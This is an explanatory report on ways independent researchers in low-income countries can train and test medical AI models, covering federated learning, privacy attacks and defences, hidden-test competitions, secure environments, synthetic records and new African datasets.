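Here n is a hospital's number of patients and w is the value it sent back. Suppose a city hospital has 900 patients and a district hospital has 100. A parameter starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.60 in the city and 0.20 in the district. The new value is (900 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0.56, which is above the starting value even though the district's patients needed a lower one. Equal weights would give 0.40, but then chance patterns among the district's 100 patients would count as much as more reliable evidence from the city's 900.

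Fabila, Garrucho and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning in low-resource settings*, tested federated learning on chest X-rays for tuberculosis at research centres in eight African countries, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mozambique and Uganda. Nigeria supplied 1,726 of the 3,380 images and Senegal 98, so the usual rule of weighting by number of images would give Nigeria 51% of the weight and Senegal 3%. The centres in Ghana and The Gambia had no X-rays of their own ready for training. They used a public collection assembled by researchers in Qatar, Bangladesh and Malaysia, so their part of the study tested the network connection without using data from their own patients.

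Most of the models trained at a single centre were useless. Those from Ethiopia and Uganda, where most images showed tuberculosis, classified every X-ray as tuberculosis. The Nigerian model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85% on its own test images, but 67% and 26% on Mozambique's. The federated model had the best balance of sensitivity and specificity across the centres. However, each centre kept only a tenth of its images for testing, about 10 in Senegal and 13 in Ethiopia, so a single X-ray could change a score by many points.

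The baseline in Fabila and colleagues' study was also easy to beat, because models trained on the public collection alone needed more than 600 images for good results, and only Nigeria had that many. A hospital with little money would want to know whether federated learning beats a cheaper method, such as adjusting a model trained on open data with a few local images. This kind of adjustment worked for pregnancy scans with only four to six patients per country.

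### How it compares with pooling the records

*Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence, a systematic review covering 160 articles and 8,149 comparisons. It compares decentralised models with models trained at one site and with models trained on records pooled from all sites. Most of the decentralised models were federated, and the rest used related methods such as swarm learning, in which hospitals exchange model updates without a central server.

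| Measure | Decentralised beat single-site | Pooled beat decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% of comparisons | 78% |
| AUC | 82% | 51% |
| Specificity | 76% | 54% |
| Overlap with an expert's outline on a scan | 72% | 78% |

Models trained on pooled data usually perform slightly better than federated ones. Where both scored at least 0.80, the pooled model was typically better by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. A hospital that can't legally pool its records therefore loses little performance by using federated training instead.

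The median gains over single-site models are far bigger, from 7.6 points for AUC to 27 for sensitivity, but the way cases were selected inflates them. They cover only the 12% to 15% of comparisons in which the single-site model fell below 0.80 and the decentralised one did not.

Decentralised models did worst at recognising rare conditions. If only one hospital in ten sees a certain form of a disease, its update to the model is diluted by nine from hospitals that never see it. This matters for a low-income country that joins a network of European hospitals, because the illnesses it most wants the model to learn may be rare or absent at the other hospitals.

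One article supplied 1,309 of the comparisons, about 16%, although Diniz and colleagues found that leaving out the biggest contributors changed most percentages by less than ten points. They didn't check for publication bias, and their search ended in March 2024. Many researchers also only simulate federated learning, by dividing one dataset among pretend hospitals on a single computer. If they divide it at random, every pretend hospital has the same kind of patients, which removes the hardest part of the problem. A researcher with no institution can run this simulation on PTB-XL, the open German collection. That is a reasonable way to develop a method, but it doesn't show whether real hospitals could use it.

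### What a poor hospital would need

The data transfer is manageable. The network that Fabila's team used has about 25 million parameters, or 100 megabytes. Sending it to a hospital and back 20 times transfers 4 gigabytes, which takes about four and a half hours on a 2-megabit-per-second connection and costs $8 at $2 a gigabyte. Interruptions are worse than low speed, because when a hospital loses power, the server must either wait for it or continue training without its patients' data. *Surviving the Edge* (2026) names unreliable networks and the limited availability of participating machines as the main difficulties in Africa.

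Even rich institutions struggle to link their computers for federated learning. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), firewalls blocked a direct connection between centres in Heidelberg and Utrecht, so Heidelberg uploaded its model to a cloud folder after each round and a program in Utrecht fetched it. The less powerful of their two machines had 125 gigabytes of memory and a professional graphics card.

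*Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur et al., 2026) describes free software that solves some of these problems. The hospital's computer makes only outgoing connections, so the hospital doesn't have to open its firewall. Once a hospital has joined, a new project takes one database query and an upload. The team ran the software between London and a hospital group in Bangkok. The British computer was a desktop with a graphics card that launched at about $2,000, well over the annual income per person at the upper limit for low-income countries.

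The hardware for federated learning is probably the easiest part to donate. The software requires a digital image archive and patient records in a standard database format, which rules out wards that use paper. Each hospital must decide on every project, and in Thailand an outside security firm reviewed the installation. Fabila and colleagues found that African institutions lacked technical staff and that some were reluctant to share even model updates because they feared losing control over their data. Federated learning therefore mainly helps hospitals that already have digital records and a foreign partner to run the server. The records can stay where they are, but a student in Kampala still has to persuade every hospital and its IT department to take part.

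### Guessing who was in the training data

Federated learning keeps patient records where they are held, but the trained model can still reveal information about them. Models tend to make more confident predictions for patients in their training data than for new ones. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's X-ray or blood results runs them through the model and, if the prediction is unusually confident, guesses that the person was in the training data. If an HIV clinic trained the model on its own patients, a correct guess reveals that the person has HIV.

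Yesmin reports that FairHealth's method cut the success rate of such attacks from 56.3% to 51.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Each hospital sends only the largest tenth of its changes to the model, encrypted so the server can add them up without reading them. Traffic fell from 1,277 to 32 megabytes, which would cut the transfer time on a 2-megabit-per-second connection from 85 minutes to about two.

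The traffic figures don't fit this description. A tenth of 1,277 megabytes is 128 megabytes, and this kind of encryption normally makes data larger. The published figure of 32 megabytes is 2.5% of the original, which matches FairHealth's example code, which discards 97.5% of the changes. The published saving may therefore come from sending only 2.5% of the changes, with no allowance for encryption. Yesmin also lists full encryption of a neural network's parameters as future work, so a hospital can't yet rely on the library for that.

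An average attack accuracy of 51.1% can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack is always right about 2 patients in 100 and guesses at random for the other 98. Its average accuracy is about 51%, close to chance, but it has completely exposed two people. Those two are likely to have unusual records, which models memorise most easily. Privacy tests should therefore report how often the attack's most confident guesses are right. Encryption protects only the updates on their way to the server. Every hospital receives the finished model, and anyone who has it can attack it.

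Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee. The hospital adds random noise so that any result is at most e^ε times as likely with a given patient's record as without it. An attacker who starts with even odds can then be right at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

of the time. That is 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 99.3% when it is 5, so the words "differentially private" mean little without the number. More noise also makes the model less accurate. Diniz and colleagues could not measure this trade-off across their 160 articles, because few reported it and those that did often tried only one level of noise.

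### Sending a finished model to the hospital

A hospital that only tests a model takes much less risk than one that helps train it. It runs the model on its own patients' data and returns a few numbers, such as the model's sensitivity. The model isn't trained on that data, so nobody can later extract the data from it. Testing is also safer for the developer, because a hospital with bad data can't spoil the model for everyone else. In FLIP, testing and training are separate kinds of job, and a hospital sees which one it is approving.

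Garcia-Dias and colleagues used only synthetic X-rays in London and Bangkok, so their study shows that the platform works across continents, but not that hospitals would approve its use on real patients. A small hospital doesn't need such a platform for a single test. If a laptop takes five seconds per X-ray, it can process X-rays from 650 patients in under an hour, though finding out which of those patients are actually sick takes much more work.

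A model file can contain harmful code, so hospital staff should run it on a computer with no internet connection. They should also leave out results for very small groups. If only one woman over 80 took part, a published sensitivity of 100% for women over 80 reveals that she has the disease.

If the score is poor, the developer can't see why. A fault in FLIP once fed a model sideways X-rays, and the scores fell without any error message. A simple safeguard is to send the model with ten open images and the answers it should give for them. If the hospital gets different answers, the problem is in the set-up rather than the patients.

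This is the most realistic route for a researcher with no institution. It takes one hospital, one approval and a doctor who is curious about the result, instead of a contract with every hospital in a network.

### Competitions with hidden test data

An organiser with restricted records can offer the same kind of test to everyone. In the PhysioNet Challenges, held yearly since the website began, teams train models on public data and submit their code, which the organisers run on data from patients whose records no team sees. Clifford, who leads the Challenges, describes rules that make cheating hard. Teams get up to five entries in a trial phase and ten afterwards, too few to find the right answers by trial and error. They must submit their training code along with the trained model, and the organisers check that the code reproduces the results.

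The Challenge organisers limit computing time so that well-equipped groups don't have a large advantage, and in recent years they have tried to let people who can't travel attend the final meeting online. None of the rules that Clifford lists requires entrants to have an employer. Entrants mostly need time, because each Challenge lasts eight or nine months and every team must write a four-page paper. About 100 teams take part, with four members on average.

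But the organisers choose the question, and they need records from a hospital willing to supply them. The 2025 Challenge shows how the format can suit a middle-income country. It took account of how many people the health system in one region of Brazil could afford to send for a definitive blood test, so a model that flagged everyone would not have won. The US National Institutes of Health, Google, Amazon and others have funded the Challenges. To hold its own Challenge, a health ministry would need a computer, a few hundred well-labelled cases and someone to run the entries, which would cost far less than a national research platform.

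### Secure research environments

Researchers in a secure environment analyse the records on the data holder's computers and can't download them. Before researchers take out a table or graph, staff check that it doesn't identify anyone, and may, for example, hide counts below ten.

This route suits detailed work that no competition covers, but every experiment costs money. If a machine with a graphics card costs $1.50 an hour and training takes 40 hours, one attempt costs $60 and ten cost $600, whether or not they succeed. Beginners pay the most because they make the most mistakes. UK Biobank's credits for poorer countries reduce the cost, but researchers still need an approved institution.

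The connection costs money as well. A remote desktop using half a megabit per second transfers 225 megabytes an hour, or 36 gigabytes over 160 hours of work. At $2 a gigabyte, that costs $72, not much less than the $93 that downloading CODE-15%, the open Brazilian ECG collection, would cost. Someone who has downloaded a file can also keep working when the internet fails.

Cheaper computing in Africa may not reduce the cost of analysing records held in secure environments. The University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) announces what would be the continent's largest university cluster for AI research, part of a £58 million programme funded by Britain and Canada. But researchers can't move records from a secure environment to Cape Town. The cluster will be more useful for open data and for records that African hospitals choose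 to store there.

Staff can read a table in a minute, but nobody can inspect a trained model's 25 million parameters and tell whether they contain traces of a patient. A cautious data holder may therefore refuse to let models out. A Ugandan team could then publish its findings but not use its own model in Kampala. Anyone planning to train a model in such an environment should ask whether they can take it out before they pay for access.

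### Synthetic records

A hospital can also publish records of invented patients who resemble its real ones. In the simplest method, a program measures patterns in the real records, such as the share of women and the range of blood pressure at each age, then uses them to generate new records one column at a time. Newer methods use neural networks. In one, a network generates records while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and training continues until the two are hard to tell apart.

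Synthetic data can still expose real patients, although Yang and colleagues write that it removes the risk of re-identification because nobody shares real patients' data. Rare groups can end up with the least accurate records and the weakest privacy. Suppose 10,000 real records include eight pregnant women with sickle cell disease. Eight cases are too few for the generator to learn how the disease changes a pregnancy. It may blend these women with the other pregnant patients, making the synthetic versions look healthier than the real women were. Or it may reproduce the eight records almost exactly, and a neighbour could recognise one of the women.

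Adding noise for privacy makes the imbalance worse. To publish a count with differential privacy at ε = 0.1, a hospital typically adds or subtracts about 10. That changes a count of 2,000 by half a percent, but a count of 8 could become 18 or −2. Researchers in a low-income country may most want to study small groups that nobody else has studied, and a safe synthetic file is likely to fail for that purpose.

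Generating synthetic patients doesn't add information about real ones. With 60 real deaths, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points. If a generator turns those deaths into 3,000 synthetic ones, the usual formula gives a margin of 1.4 points, but that figure is misleading because the evidence still comes from only 60 patients.

There is little evidence from practice to counter these concerns. Only 16 of the 710 decentralised models in Diniz and colleagues' review used synthetic data alone. Synthetic data can, however, be used to develop and test methods before they are run on real data. Garcia-Dias and colleagues did not need a formal ethics review to test their network, because none of the X-rays belonged to a real person. A programmer in Malawi with no institution could write an analysis using a hospital's synthetic file, then ask the hospital to run the program on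 the real one. The hospital should clearly label the file as synthetic, because a later paper may drop the word, as happened with FairHealth's synthetic regional scores.

### New datasets under local control

None of these routes helps if the records don't exist or are too low in quality to use. Several African projects are now collecting their own data, mostly with foreign money.

*PaliGemma-CXR* (2025) used chest X-rays from people with suspected tuberculosis at urban and rural hospitals in Uganda. Collecting them took more than a year and required data-sharing agreements and approval from a hospital ethics committee and the national research council. The paper gives a total of 1,835 images, but its figures for the individual sites add up to 2,028. Two trained readers reviewed every image, which at three minutes per reading comes to about 184 hours of skilled work. The collection is less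 than a fiftieth the size of ChestX-ray14, the open American set, but it has more than twice as many images as the open tuberculosis sets from Shenzhen and Montgomery County combined, and it shows the patients a Ugandan clinic would see.

AFRICAI-RI, a four-year project funded by the European Union, is building a network for images of tuberculosis and pneumonia at ten African clinical sites. BIGR, an imaging group in Rotterdam that leads much of the technical work, explains in *AFRICAI-RI* (2025) that images will stay at each site while a central catalogue lists what exists. A public catalogue alone would help outsiders, who often can't find out which records a hospital has. African institutions have some control over the project, with the Medical Research Council in The Gambia jointly leading the work on infrastructure, but BIGR names the University of Barcelona as the coordinator. The project's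 published descriptions don't explain how someone outside the 14 partner institutions could apply to use the images.

South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, pays for more of its own research. A new unit for AI and African population health began work at the University of Cape Town in August 2026, according to Whitehead's *SAMRC and UCT Launch AI Unit Built Around African Health Data* (2026). The South African Medical Research Council (SAMRC), which commissioned the unit and lists it among seven new ones, gives April 1 as the official start. The unit plans to work on genetics and medical images and to release TorchAfrica, a free collection of models trained on African data (SAMRC, *AI for African Population Health*).

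TorchAfrica could help an independent researcher more than another restricted dataset would, because someone in Lilongwe could download a model and adjust it with a few local images without applying for access to the records it was trained on. Publishing a model also publishes whatever it has memorised, so the unit should test for membership inference before each release. "African" is also a broad label, and a model trained mostly on data from Cape Town may suit a clinic in Malawi little better than one from São Paulo.

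Grants for such work are large but temporary. ITWeb's *R101m UCT project brings AI microscopy to Africa* (2026) reports that the Wellcome Trust is giving £4.4 million over four years to a Cape Town-led programme on microscopy and infectious disease. This averages £1.1 million a year for five institutions, including one in Uganda. Google's charitable arm gave the same university $1.6 million for a tool to predict how African patients respond to medicines. The university was one of 17 winners out of more than 3,000 applicants, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). A new college in Burundi lacks the staff and track record that help a previous winner get another grant.

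Running costs are the weak point because storage, repairs and a data manager's salary continue after the grant ends. The Demographic and Health Surveys stopped handling new requests when they lost their American funding after four decades. A hospital that builds a dataset should know from the start who will pay for it in the fifth year. In *Breaking Barriers*, Ismaila proposes an African biobank of medical images, with charities raising the money and governments setting the rules, but it is still only a proposal.

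Access terms can matter as much as money. A hospital that has paid for 1,800 labelled X-rays may not want to give them away, and its patients may not want it to. It could instead keep 300 of them as a hidden test set and, once a month, run the models of anyone who sends working code. This would take a few hours of one person's time. A self-taught programmer would get a trustworthy test result on data from African patients, and the hospital would learn which models work on its own patients.
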